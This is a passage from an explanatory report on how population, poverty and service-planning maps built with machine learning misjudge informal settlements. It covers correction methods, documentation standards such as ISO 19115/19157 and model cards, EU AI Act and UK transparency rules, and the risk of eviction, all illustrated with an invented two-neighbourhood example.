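where p is the share of correct predictions in the circle and q is the share in the patch. If a model is right 80% of the time in both halves of a circle, the score is 0. If it is right 95% of the time in one half and 65% in the other, the score is about 0.10. The score for the whole map is an average over many circles. The package also includes two older scores, one for whether the test points themselves cluster and one for whether wrong predictions tend to be next to each other.

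Wang and colleagues found no strong relation between accuracy and these scores across models, so high overall accuracy doesn't rule out clustered errors. Most of their tests involved recognising species, buildings or land use in images, so they provide little direct evidence about poverty or population models.

The score would be the same if the richer half had the 65% accuracy, so an analyst still has to check who lives where the errors are. The package also skips circles in which every prediction is wrong, because the formula can give infinite values there, and those may be the places that matter most. It also needs a lot of data. Wang and colleagues chose settings that put at least 100 test points in each circle, so a sample of 126 areas would be barely enough for one circle.

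Wongso and colleagues identified a further limit in 2026, which is that these scores depend partly on how many errors a model makes, wherever they fall. The researchers correct for this by randomly shuffling the right and wrong results among the same locations, scoring the shuffled map, and subtracting that score from the original. The corrected score is zero on average when errors are spread at random.

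Even the corrected score means little when a model's accuracy is close to chance. Given only coordinates, the open-weight models that Wongso and colleagues tested identified the subject of at most 6.8% of everyday photos, compared with 1% for guessing. Nearly every prediction was wrong, so there was hardly any variation to map.

The GeoBS results include a similar case. On one set of satellite images, OpenAI's older GPT-4o model was right 5.7% of the time and had a square-patch score of 3.8. A specialised model, CROMA, was right 52.7% of the time and scored 61.5. GPT-4o fails almost everywhere, but the scores alone would make it look much fairer to different places than CROMA.

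### When the reference data miss the same people

A survey that draws its sample from census lists cannot independently check a model trained on the census, because both will probably miss Creekside's hidden tenants. The guarantee that Wadoux and colleagues describe holds only if every unit in the population has some chance of being selected, and a household that is not on any list cannot be selected.

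Part of the solution is to sample land instead of households. The analyst draws random squares from the whole city, including those that appear empty, as when checking a building map, and sends people to count the residents of each. The resulting sample is drawn from the whole area where people will use the map and collected independently of the training data, as *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) recommends. Surveyors still have to find people who avoid officials, so it helps to work with residents' groups. The groups' own counts have weaknesses, but they tend to miss different people from those the surveyors miss.

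Records that miss people for different reasons than the reference data does, such as a vaccination team's list, are also useful. The analyst can match them to the reference data, as census staff match a recount to the original count, though residents who avoid both will still be missing.

Where nobody can do this fieldwork, the analyst can still calculate how much the missing people would matter:

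true error = (1 + measured error) × (1 − share missing from the reference data) − 1

Suppose a model predicts 45,000 residents for Creekside and the reference data also give 45,000, so the measured error is zero.

| Share of residents missing from the reference data | True population | True error | Clinics needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45,000 | 0% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 50,000 | −10% | 5.0 |
| 25% | 60,000 | −25% | 6.0 |
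| 40% | 75,000 | −40% | 7.5 |

A city that planned five clinics would need a sixth if the true population were above 55,000, that is, if the reference data missed more than 18% of residents. A gap that large is quite possible in one informal settlement, since South Africa's 2022 census may have missed a larger share nationally. The planner should therefore record Creekside as untested rather than as a pass for the model, and pay for a field count before fixing the number of clinics.

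## Choosing a correction

A field count will show how far off the estimate for Creekside is, but the right correction depends on what caused the error. Raising the census total alone, for example, barely increased Creekside's share of the clinics.

| Cause | Correction | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The grid treats all built-up land as equally crowded | Weight land by sampled density | Counts in sample plots from each kind of neighbourhood |
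| The settlement layer lacks some buildings | Add them | Recent images or fieldwork |
| The census missed people | Raise the total | A second count |
| Residents report some problems less often in some areas | Divide by the reporting rate | Repeat reports or inspections |
| Predictions are too high for one group and too low for another | Recalibrate each group | Labels, and the group of every area |
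| Predictions shrink toward the mean | Stretch them | Labels held out of training, or a new survey |
| The training data include few examples of some places | Collect more there | A way to tell which places those are |
| The model accurately predicts the results of past exclusion | Change the model's target or the spending rule | A decision about what residents should get |

### Weighting land by sampled density

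Most of Creekside's residents disappeared from the grid because it treated all built-up land alike. To measure the difference, enumerators count everyone in a random sample of small plots in each kind of neighbourhood. The analyst averages the counts to get a density for each kind and then divides the census total:

people in a neighbourhood = census total × (its density × its built-up land) / (the same product, added up over all neighbourhoods)

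Suppose the plots give the true densities, 10,000 people per km² in Hillside and 40,000 in Creekside. The settlement layer shows 6 km² of built-up land in Hillside and 1 km² in Creekside. Multiplying density by area gives 60,000 and 40,000, so Creekside gets 40% of the census total of 102,000. The next rows add the other two corrections.

| Corrections so far | Creekside | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
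| None | 14,571 | 87,429 |
| Weight land by density | 40,800 | 61,200 |
| Also add Creekside's missing buildings | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| Also correct the undercount | 60,000 | 60,000 |

After the first correction, two population estimates can agree even though both are wrong. Density times mapped land gives 100,000 people for the district, close to the census's 102,000. Both are at least 15% too low, the first because buildings are missing from the map and the second because the census missed people. Once the missing buildings are mapped, the sampled densities give 120,000, which reveals the census undercount. The analyst can then use the densities directly and ignore the census total, which makes sense if the undercount is larger than the sampling error.

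That sampling error can be substantial. If one-hectare plots in Creekside average 400 people with a standard deviation of 200, a sample of 16 plots has a standard error of 50 people, or 12.5%. If the sampled density were one standard error too low or too high (35,000 or 45,000 people per km²), the first correction would give Creekside 37,600 or 43,700 people instead of 40,800. The error in this estimate is smaller, about 7–8%, because the fixed census total offsets part of the sampling error.

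A bigger danger is putting land in the wrong category. If the layer of settlement types lists Creekside as ordinary housing, Creekside gets Hillside's density and its estimate falls back to 14,571. Using one average density for all informal settlements causes a similar problem when some are much more crowded than others.

Household surveys can sometimes replace special counts. *High-resolution population estimation using household survey data and building footprints* (2021) uses both sources to estimate the population of five provinces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Building outlines were the best guide to where people lived, but their coverage varied with forest cover and the age of the images, which dated from 2009 to 2019. A settlement built after its area was imaged would be missing, even if the density estimates were accurate.

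Tests on a simulated population of Khomas, Namibia, show how much population estimates can gain from better data. In *Improving the accuracy of gridded population estimates in cities and slums*, Thomson, Stevens and colleagues (2022) ran four versions of WorldPop's model on this population, 29.5% of whom lived in slums. The unconstrained model used 23 standard layers, and the constrained model added ten measures of buildings and placed people only on settled land. The researchers trained each model with and without population counts from 15 slum communities.

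| Version | Estimated share living in slums |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained, with or without slum counts | 20% or less |
| Constrained, with building data | 27.1% |
| Constrained, with building data and slum counts | 27.0% |

The constrained model missed about one in 12 slum residents, while the unconstrained one missed about a third or more. The researchers conclude that slum counts improved the estimates further. That may be true of individual squares, but the counts did not improve the slum share, probably because examples of dense places help little unless some layer shows the model where else such places are.

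The real gain could be smaller. Thomson and colleagues gave every version the true population totals, so the test leaves out the census undercount. They also took the slum counts from the simulated population, so these had none of the errors in residents' own counts. They had placed the simulated households on buildings traced from images, which favours a model that uses building data.

### Recalibrating each group

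Recalibration adjusts a model's output after training. Aiken and colleagues tested two forms of it on their satellite poverty maps for ten countries.

Mean recalibration adds a fixed amount to every prediction in a group, so that the group's average prediction matches its average in the training surveys. Suppose a model's predictions average 57 in urban areas and 42 in rural ones, and the surveys average 60 and 40. The analyst then adds 3 to every urban prediction and subtracts 2 from every rural one.

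This correction often brought simulated aid programmes closer to those based on survey data, and it explained up to two percentage points more of the variation. But it sent more aid to rural areas in every country, because it widened the predicted gap between town and countryside. In the Philippines and the United States, where the original maps already missed the urban poor, that could make the bias worse. In Mexico, it gave rural areas too much aid when the original map had not.

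In the invented figures, a poor urban area has a true wealth of 25 and a prediction of 46. The correction raises the prediction to 49, even further above the cutoff of 45 for a programme. The average for urban areas is now right, but the prediction for the poorest of them is worse.

The other form, selection threshold calibration, keeps the predictions unchanged and gives each group its own cutoff. If the surveys show that 50 of the 200 poorest areas are urban, the analyst picks the 50 urban and 150 rural areas with the lowest predicted wealth. In all ten countries, the resulting urban-rural split was statistically indistinguishable from the one based on survey wealth. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had estimated the urban and rural shares from a random sample of the same areas. The shares would be out of date in a country whose urban poverty has grown since the survey.

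Group cutoffs set how many urban areas get aid, but not which ones. Neither method changes the order of areas inside a group, so a programme for the poorest urban areas would miss as many of them as before.

When Aiken and colleagues replaced each area's known urban or rural status with a status predicted from satellite images, mean recalibration made no significant difference in most countries and group cutoffs did not reduce the bias. They suggest that the predicted status adds little because the wealth predictions already contain much the same information. A city that wants to recalibrate formal and informal areas separately should therefore get its list of informal settlements from field visits or residents' groups, not from the satellite images the model uses.

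### Undoing shrinkage

Pettersson and colleagues compared several ways to reverse shrinkage. They wanted a wealth map that one team could make and many others could use to evaluate aid, without each team paying for a new survey.

**Linear correction.** The analyst holds some labelled areas out of training, estimates k and m from them, and solves the shrinkage line for the truth:

corrected value = (prediction − m) / k

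With a k of 0.6 and an m of 20, the correction changes the poor area's prediction from 32 to (32 − 20) / 0.6 = 20, its true wealth. Dividing by k also multiplies random error by 1/k, so an error of 6 points becomes 10. If true wealth has a standard deviation of 20, the typical error for a single area rises from 12.6 to 16.3 points. The corrected values are better for averaging across areas or setting payments in proportion to poverty, but the original values are, on average, closer to the truth for a single area. The correction does not change the order of areas.

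A single line can also miss differences between groups. In the earlier example of a model that mostly detects whether a place is urban, k was 0.4 within each group, and a poor urban area with a true wealth of 25 got a prediction of 46. If the two groups are equally large and wealth varies as much within each as between them, the national line has a k of 0.7 and an m of 15. Correcting the prediction with the national line gives 44, while the urban line, with a k of 0.4 and an m of 36, gives the true value of 25. However, fitting the urban line requires enough labelled urban areas.

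**Tweedie's correction** moves each prediction away from the values where predictions are most common. The size of the move depends on how noisy the predictions are and how steeply their frequency changes there. Suppose the predictions form a bell curve centred on 50 with a variance of 240, and their errors have a variance of 160. A prediction of 32 is 18 below the centre, so it moves down by 18 × 160 / 240 = 12 points, to 20. Linear correction gives the same answer here, but the two differ when the predictions do not form a bell curve.

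If predictions cluster around a rural peak and an urban peak, a poor urban area at 46 is on the upper side of the rural peak, so Tweedie's correction moves it up when it should go down. With the setting the researchers used in their experiments, the formula as printed would also pull predictions toward the middle, the opposite of the effect they report. Analysts should therefore check the direction of the adjustment on held-out areas before using it.

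**Prediction-powered inference.** This requires new labels from the place where the analyst will use the map. Surveyors visit a random sample of areas, and the analyst subtracts the average error found there:

corrected average = average prediction for all areas − average of (prediction − survey value) in the sample

If a model's predictions for a city's informal settlements average 46, and surveyors who visit 36 of the settlements find the predictions there 16 points too high on average, the corrected average is 30. This works even if the model is badly wrong in informal settlements, provided the 36 are chosen at random. It corrects only the average, so it does not show which settlement is poorest.

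The advantage over an ordinary survey depends on how much of the variation the model explains. With a standard deviation of 20, a survey of 36 areas alone has a standard error of 3.3 points. If the model explains 60% of the variation, prediction-powered inference cuts this to about 2.1, which would otherwise require surveying 90 areas. In general, using the model is equivalent to surveying 1 / (1 − share explained) times as many areas. If the model explains 19%, the most that Zhang and colleagues' random forest explained for population in Nigeria, this is equivalent to surveying only 23% more areas.

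Pettersson and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated data in which they knew the true effect of a programme. The slope in the table is 1 if estimated effects increase by the same amount as true effects.

| Method | Slope | Average error in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Linear correction | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Prediction-powered inference, new labels for 10% of places | 0.99 | 0.19 |
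| Retraining with a penalty for bias | 0.64 | 0.37 |

The gains were smaller on about 69,000 African survey clusters, partly because the original predictions, with a slope of about 0.8, had less shrinkage to remove. For district averages, Tweedie's correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points on the 100-point wealth index. The slope reached 0.99 in districts with at least 100 clusters, so the method seems to need large groups.

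The researchers also compared wealth in districts where the World Bank or the Chinese government had funded projects with wealth in districts that had none, first using survey data and then using predictions. The differences partly reflect where donors chose to work, but the test measures only how closely the surveyed and predicted differences match. The gap between them averaged 0.69 points with the original predictions and 0.57 with Tweedie's correction. When 10% of the labels were new, prediction-powered inference gave a gap of 0.73, which was worse than no correction, but it did better than Tweedie's correction as the number of new labels grew.

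The correction did not improve every comparison. For Chinese transport projects, it moved the estimated gap from 18.8 to 19.2 points, while the gap in the surveys was 20.2. For Chinese education projects, the original estimate already matched the surveys at 13.0, and the correction moved it to 13.4. Pettersson and colleagues warn that their methods correct only shrinkage, so if a map's labels overstate wealth in informal settlements, the corrected map would too.

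### Changing how the model learns

The penalty in the last row of the table, which Nathan Ratledge and others proposed, requires retraining the model, so someone who has only the finished map cannot use it. It divides places into fifths by wealth and adds to the usual squared error a term based on the largest average bias in any fifth. On the African data it removed almost all the shrinkage, with a slope of 0.99, but the share of variation explained fell from about 75% to between 67% and 70%.

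#### Sampling under-served groups

When a model does badly for a group because its training data includes few examples from that group, the obvious remedy is to collect more. *Mind the Gaps* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule for doing this on phone data from Texas. The model lists 20 places a user might visit in the next week, and its prediction counts as correct if the user visits at least one. Across 4.9 million users, the paper estimated the model's accuracy at 39.0% for white users, 35.5% for Hispanic users, 34.6% for Asian users and 33.5% for Black users.

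The rule chooses whose data to buy next. Each group gets a sampling weight of

weight = [accuracy × (users already sampled + 1)]^−β

where β controls how strongly the rule favours under-served groups. If β is 0, every user has the same chance of selection. If β is 1, a group with 40% accuracy and 500 users gets about 2.5 times the weight of one with 50% accuracy and 1,000 users. The researchers' main test used a β of 100, at which nearly every new user comes from the group with the smallest product. The sample therefore ends up with fairly similar numbers from each group, as long as enough people remain to choose from.

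Kumar and colleagues measured disparity by adding up the accuracy gaps between all pairs of groups. They report reducing it by up to 40%, with the largest reductions in the early rounds, when data were scarce. By the last round in Tarrant County, disparity was 37% lower for one type of model and 8% lower for another. For the first type, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 48.1% for Black users and from 45.0% to 47.4% for Asian users, and fell from 52.6% to 52.3% for white users. Overall accuracy barely changed.

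These group figures are based on guesses, because nobody had recorded the users' race. For the sampling tests, software sorted users into four clusters by their travel patterns, forcing the cluster sizes to match the census shares of the four racial groups. The experiment is good evidence that balanced sampling evens out accuracy between clusters of travellers, but weaker evidence that it does so between racial groups. Balanced sampling also leaves out people without phones, and it does not help when the labels are wrong. For a poverty map, the equivalent is sending more survey teams to informal settlements, which an analyst can identify on the ground.

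#### Training for unseen regions

A model can also fail because its training regions differ from the place where planners use it. *Urban-R1* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) trains an open model of 7 billion parameters to estimate GDP, carbon emissions, population, poverty and house prices from a satellite image, coordinates, an address and the names of nearby places. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the right answer. *Urban-R1* instead has the model write several answers for each region, scores them for accuracy and format, and reinforces those that score above the average for that region. The method is called group relative policy optimisation, where "group" means this set of answers, not a group of people.

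The table gives the rank correlation with the true values in regions left out of training.

| Quantity | GPT-4o, no extra training | Same base model, ordinary fine-tuning | Urban-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| GDP | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Population | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| House prices | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

These gains for poverty and house prices are large, given only 1,000 to 1,270 training regions for each quantity. GPT-4o is an old model, so the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more informative. Wang and colleagues treat a higher rank correlation as lower geographic bias, but a model could rank regions almost perfectly and still overestimate wealth in all the poor ones. A planner would need to compare errors in richer and poorer areas as well.

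The model also depends heavily on text. Without the address, coordinates and place names, its house-price estimates in familiar regions were worse than predicting the average price for every region. An informal settlement with few named places could therefore get poor estimates.

#### Calibrating night-time lights locally

For night-time lights, the easiest improvement is to estimate the slope of the relation between light and economic activity separately from its level. Fiaschi and colleagues fitted one slope to small areas in Brazil, Italy and the United States. When they estimated a separate level for each country and year from local data, the typical error in economic activity per km² was a factor of about 1.6. With a single shared level, the error was hardly larger. When they set the level from national totals, estimates were off in one direction by a factor of about 1.7 on average,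 and the typical error rose to a factor of 1.9.

An analyst can use a modest survey to correct the average level of the predictions. If predictions for 20 surveyed districts are on average 40% too low, multiplying all the predictions by 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, removes the average error but not the scatter between districts. Letting the slope flatten at low brightness reduced the worst errors in most of the countries but barely changed the average fit. In cities where the poorer neighbourhoods are brighter, the analyst needs local income data to correct the slope as well as the level.

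### Accurate predictions of past exclusion

The city's plan can be unfair even if the city corrects every error described so far. Suppose each resident would visit a clinic twice a year, which comes to 120,000 visits in Hillside and 120,000 in Creekside. A clinic can handle 20,000 visits a year, so Hillside's nine clinics record all of its residents' visits, but Creekside's one clinic records only 20,000. A model trained on these records forecasts 120,000 visits for Hillside and 20,000 for Creekside. Recalibration cannot help, because the forecast matches the next year's records. If the city divides 12 new clinics in proportion to the forecast, Hillside gets 10.3 and Creekside gets 1.7.

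One option is to predict need instead of past demand. The simplest version multiplies the number of residents by two visits, which gives each neighbourhood 120,000 visits and six of the new clinics. A better version would allow for age and illness, but it raises several difficulties:

- Someone has to set the standard. Two visits a year may be too few in a settlement with many small children and unsafe water. A model of past visits also contains a standard, namely that current use is adequate, but fewer people notice it.
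- Data on illness often come from clinics. A model that estimates need from diagnosed cases, as in the Nairobi tuberculosis study, would again favour places that already have doctors.
- Residents may not come. If people in Creekside fear that staff will pass their addresses to the police, six new clinics could stand half empty. A mobile clinic could test this for a few months before the city builds anything.
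- The forecast will look bad in ordinary tests. Next year's visits will still be low in Creekside, so the old model will score better, as the complaints-only model did in New York. The city needs a household survey of unmet need to judge the new one.

Another option is to guarantee a minimum level of service and use the model only to allocate the rest. If the city promises one new clinic for every 15,000 residents, each neighbourhood gets four. Dividing the other four by predicted visits brings Hillside's total to 7.4 and Creekside's to 4.6. This is a partial remedy, and it depends on the population count. With the uncorrected grid, the guarantee gives Hillside 5.8 clinics and Creekside 1.0, and the final split is 10.3 to 1.7, the same as with no guarantee.

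A guarantee based on distance, such as a clinic within 1 km of every home, does not depend on population counts. It still needs a complete map of homes, and it ignores crowding, so a compact settlement of 60,000 people could be left with one clinic. Guarantees also cost much more per person in thinly populated areas than in crowded ones. A council under financial pressure may treat the guaranteed minimum as all it owes.

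The city could also decide without a model, for example by ranking neighbourhoods by residents per clinic and building in the worst-served first. Residents can check and dispute such a rule. But the decision can still be biased without a model. Officials may listen most to the neighbourhoods that complain most, and in the Baltimore simulations, going back to an older hot-spot map usually widened the racial gap in policing. A simple rule can also be much less accurate than a model, as picking the darkest divisions was in Sri Lanka.

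The choice also depends on the number of places. A city with 25 informal settlements can send a team to all of them, so it has little need to predict which is worst served. A government choosing among Sri Lanka's 13,985 divisions would need something close to a new census to visit them all.

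## Documenting gaps for the people who use the data

When a city corrects its population grid, the correction helps only the people who know about it. If engineers in the flood office downloaded the old grid last year, they will keep planning for 14,571 residents in Creekside, because nothing in the file shows that the figure is wrong. Someone has to record what is wrong with the data where the next user will see it.

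### What a user needs to know

A user needs to know the source and date of each input, which places the data leave out, the size and direction of the error in each type of neighbourhood, which uses the data can't support, and which office corrects mistakes.

A list of inputs can mislead readers when the inputs overlap. The Dutch livability model added satellite embeddings to four other kinds of input, so a list would suggest five separate sources. Khot and colleagues caution that the three embeddings were trained on overlapping satellite data, and that the model's other inputs come from related products. A useful list traces each input to its original census round, satellite and year.

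Users also need to know where an input was missing, because they may not be able to tell from the predictions. When Khot and colleagues replaced the satellite images with zeros after training, the basic model's typical error rose from 0.106 to 0.156, but with the AlphaEarth embedding it rose only from 0.098 to 0.112. This robustness is useful, but it also means that predictions for a place without images can look as normal as any others.

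Documentation should also include definitions. Li and colleagues mapped slum populations using UN-Habitat's definition of a slum household, but they added access to electricity as a criterion and dropped security of tenure because no internationally comparable data on it exist. A family with solid walls, piped water and electricity therefore doesn't count as living in slum conditions, even if the landowner could evict it at any time. The paper explains this choice, but a planner who has only the map file could easily miss it.

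### Standards, datasheets and model cards

ISO 19115 is the international standard for metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies a geographic dataset. It has fields for sources, processing steps, dates, the area covered, a contact and limits on use. It also has a field for limitations that users discover.

Under ISO 19157, the standard for geographic data quality, producers can report missing and surplus items, errors of position and category, and how current the data are. They also choose whether each measurement covers the whole file or part of it. The settlement layer for Hillside and Creekside includes 7 of the district's 7.5 km² of built-up land, so a producer could report it as 93% complete. Reported by neighbourhood, it is 100% complete in Hillside and 67% in Creekside. Both reports could follow the standard, but only the second would show a clinic planner that a third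 of Creekside's built-up land is missing from the layer.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. In a datasheet, the producer answers questions about why and how the dataset was made, what is missing from it, what it should not be used for and who maintains it. The questions suit any kind of data, so a producer can answer all of them without reporting errors by neighbourhood.

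Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe trained models and report their accuracy for separate groups. The developer chooses the groups, so a card that compares only urban and rural areas could hide a model's failure in poor urban neighborhoods.

Some population grids come with a range for each square, usually because a statistical model produced the estimates. Suppose a grid gives 300 to 500 residents for each of Creekside's 100 mapped one-hectare squares, with a central estimate of 40,000 for the neighbourhood. If the squares' errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the range for the total is about 39,000 to 41,000. If all the squares share one error in the assumed density, the range is 30,000 to 50,000. A user can't tell which range is right from the squares' ranges alone. Neither range includes the true population of 60,000, because a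 grid that places people only on mapped buildings gives the 50 unmapped hectares a population of zero, with no uncertainty.

| Tool | Sources and dates | Places left out | Error by neighbourhood | Unsuitable uses | Route for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 19115 metadata | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | A contact |
| ISO 19157 quality report | No | Yes | Optional | No | No |
| Datasheet | Yes | Yes | Optional | Yes | A contact |
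| Model card | Yes | Partly | For groups the developer chooses | Yes | A contact |
| Range for each square | No | No | Only the error that the model includes | No | No |

The forms in the table help only if people fill them in, which often doesn't happen. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data had the least content. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 32,111 model cards, where developers usually described the training but often left out limitations and evaluation.

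Evidence that anyone reads these documents is weaker. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models, weekly downloads rose moderately, but a download doesn't show that somebody read the card or changed a decision because of it. Both studies cover machine learning in general, so the rates for map layers could differ.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts detailed duties on the developers of systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the data rules as amended in July 2026. Developers must:

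- keep track of where the data came from and how people collected and prepared them;
- set out their assumptions about what the data measure;
- identify gaps that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them;
- look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's output influences its future inputs;
- use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors;
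- take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the system's use.

Several of these closely fit the problems of urban models. The rule about outputs and inputs describes the loop in which patrols create the records that attract more patrols. The geographical rule would apply to a model trained in planned suburbs for use in Creekside, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", so much depends on how the developer describes that purpose. Developers may meet the quality rules by combining datasets, so they could make up for a poor census with a field count. If a system involves no training, the rules cover only its test data.

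Article 10 regulates how developers handle data but does not require them to publish anything, so a resident of Creekside who wanted to know the error there would have to ask for it.

Testing for bias against an ethnic group requires data that privacy law normally restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extends an exception for such tests to developers and users of systems that are not high-risk, who may process sensitive data only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. An analyst covered by the exception could avoid guessing people's ethnicity, whereas the researchers in the Texas phone study had to guess race.

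#### Which urban systems count as high-risk

The European Commission has published examples for *Law Enforcement* and *Critical Infrastructure*, and it also has a set for public services.

| System | High-risk in these examples? |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for social housing | Yes |
| Adjusting traffic lights from live traffic data | Yes |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
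| Recommending where to send crews during a wildfire | Yes |
| Analysing traffic without controlling it | No |
| Forecasting local energy use | No |
| Identifying flood-prone regions | No |
| Predicting burglary in a neighbourhood | No |
| Scoring neighbourhoods for crime without profiling individuals | No |

A "no" means that a system falls outside the category under discussion, but it could still fall into another. The examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

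Most of the models that planners use to compare neighbourhoods seem to fall outside these categories. The Commission's reason is that a forecast for a location doesn't assess particular people, except insofar as they are in a risky area. But errors in map layers affect people through these forecasts. Creekside's residents all have fewer clinics or more police stops, even though they get no individual scores. By the Commission's logic, a model that divides clinics between neighbourhoods is probably also exempt, because it doesn't judge anyone's eligibility. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also list place-based crime prediction as outside the Act's ban on some kinds of predictive policing.

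The kind of software that researchers simulated in Oakland and Baltimore is therefore not banned, and the Commission does not consider it high-risk. A city can still apply Article 10 by writing its requirements into a purchase contract.

#### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Article 10 does not yet apply to anyone. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for most of the uses above and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already in service before the rules start must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that bought a housing model in 2026 and left it unchanged could use it until August 2030 without meeting Article 10.

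The EU postponed the start partly because technical standards were late. Developers who follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the matching rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

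### Transparency records in the United Kingdom

British central government departments must publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The template has entries for the completeness of the data and for how people can appeal. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said the standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public.

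Unlike the EU's high-risk category, this could include a model that ranks neighbourhoods. But councils own most such models, and the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to take part. Departments may also withhold details that could endanger people, prejudice law enforcement or help someone game the system.

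Publication of Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) records was slow at first. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, although the requirement dates from 2024. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who worked on the rollout, says in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that teams that agree in a meeting do not necessarily submit their records at once. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* lists 136 records from 73 public bodies but does not date the count. Calculating the share of tools that have a record would also require a count of the tools in use.

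According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, officials analysed published records in March 2026 to judge how well they increase public understanding and trust. This analysis can show whether the records are clear and complete, but not how many residents have read one.

Guidance elsewhere is mostly voluntary and general. Amsterdam and Helsinki have run public registers of city algorithms since 2020, but a register of algorithms doesn't describe the geospatial layers those algorithms use. The United Nations' Integrated Geospatial Information Framework guides governments in organising their national mapping agencies, laws and standards, so a planner who wants to check one layer will find ISO 19157 more useful.

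### When a map puts residents at risk

Documenting Creekside honestly means recording that it exists, which could lead to new clinics or to demolition. In May 2020, during Nairobi's first Covid-19 restrictions, city officials evicted between 5,000 and 8,000 people from their homes. In Port Harcourt, government demolitions displace tens of thousands of waterfront residents each year. There is no evidence that a published map led to the evictions or the demolitions, and a government that wants land can find the settlement on it in a satellite image. But a map can add a boundary, a population figure and a note that the residents have no title to the land.

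Some researchers blur locations to protect the people who live there. Li and colleagues note that precise slum boundaries may need obscuring because the residents are already vulnerable. The Demographic and Health Surveys shift the coordinates of rural clusters by up to 5 km, and occasionally 10 km, while keeping them inside the same administrative area. These shifts made distances to schools and government offices unreliable, so Li and colleagues left those distances out of their model, even though distance to services is often what a planner most wants to know.

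Shifting a boundary does even more damage. If Creekside were a square of 1.5 km², moving its outline 1 km east would leave only about 18% of the outline over Creekside. An engineer who laid a flood map over the shifted outline would mostly be measuring neighbouring land. It is safer to publish one total for a larger area and withhold the exact outline.

Many residents' groups want their settlements mapped. By 2021, members of Slum Dwellers International had profiled more than 7,700 settlements in over 220 cities. Besides a boundary and a population, a profile can include the settlement's legal status and residents' priorities. The groups use the profiles to lobby and to plan improvements, and they use the mapping itself to organise. In Nairobi, some groups have upgraded their settlements jointly with the local government. The federation's website displays the boundaries but doesn't offer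 them for download. This slows misuse but doesn't prevent it, because people can roughly retrace a boundary from a screenshot.

Leaving a settlement out of the data also harms its residents, because officials can clear land recorded as vacant without having to say how many people lost their homes. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that some governments withhold slum data to protect a city's image. A ministry that withholds a map "for residents' safety" should be able to show that the residents asked it to.

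The people who would lose their homes should have the main say, and a residents' committee is the usual way to ask them. But a committee of landlords may want something different from their tenants, so the mappers should also talk to tenants separately. These discussions are easier if they treat each kind of data separately. Planning a clinic requires the number of residents and a rough location, but not the outline of every home or a list of who lacks title.

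If residents prefer to stay off the public map, the city should still count them, because recording their land as empty would repeat the original error. The public grid can give one total for Creekside and adjacent areas, while the health department receives the separate figure under an agreement that bars its use for evictions. If residents have reason to doubt that the government will honor the agreement, they may be wiser to keep the outline themselves.

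### A statement to copy

The statement below describes the uncorrected population grid of Hillside and Creekside. Its dates and offices are invented. A city should store such a statement in the data file's metadata as well as on a web page, because people pass files on without the page. The sources and unsuitable uses go in the ISO 19115 record, and the errors go in an ISO 19157 report with a separate scope for each neighbourhood.

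| Population grid, Hillside and Creekside district | Statement of 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Content | Estimated number of residents in each 100-metre square. |
| Sources and dates | Census of March 2023, which counted 102,000 people in the district. Built-up land from satellite images taken in 2021. The producer spread the census total evenly over the built-up land. |
| Places left out | 0.5 km² of Creekside's 1.5 km² of built-up land. Squares there have a value of 0. Treat them as "no data". |
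| Error, informal housing (Creekside) | 76% too low: 14,571 in the grid, 60,000 in the field count. |
| Error, planned housing (Hillside) | 46% too high: 87,429 in the grid, 60,000 in the field count. |
| Error, whole district | 15% too low. |
| How the city checked | Enumerators visited every building in October 2026. They may have missed tenants who avoid officials, so the true shortfall in Creekside may be larger. |
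| Suitable uses | Rough population of the whole district, allowing for the 15% shortfall. |
| Unsuitable uses | Siting clinics, comparing the two neighbourhoods, estimating flood exposure, or calculating rates per resident. Use the field count for these. |
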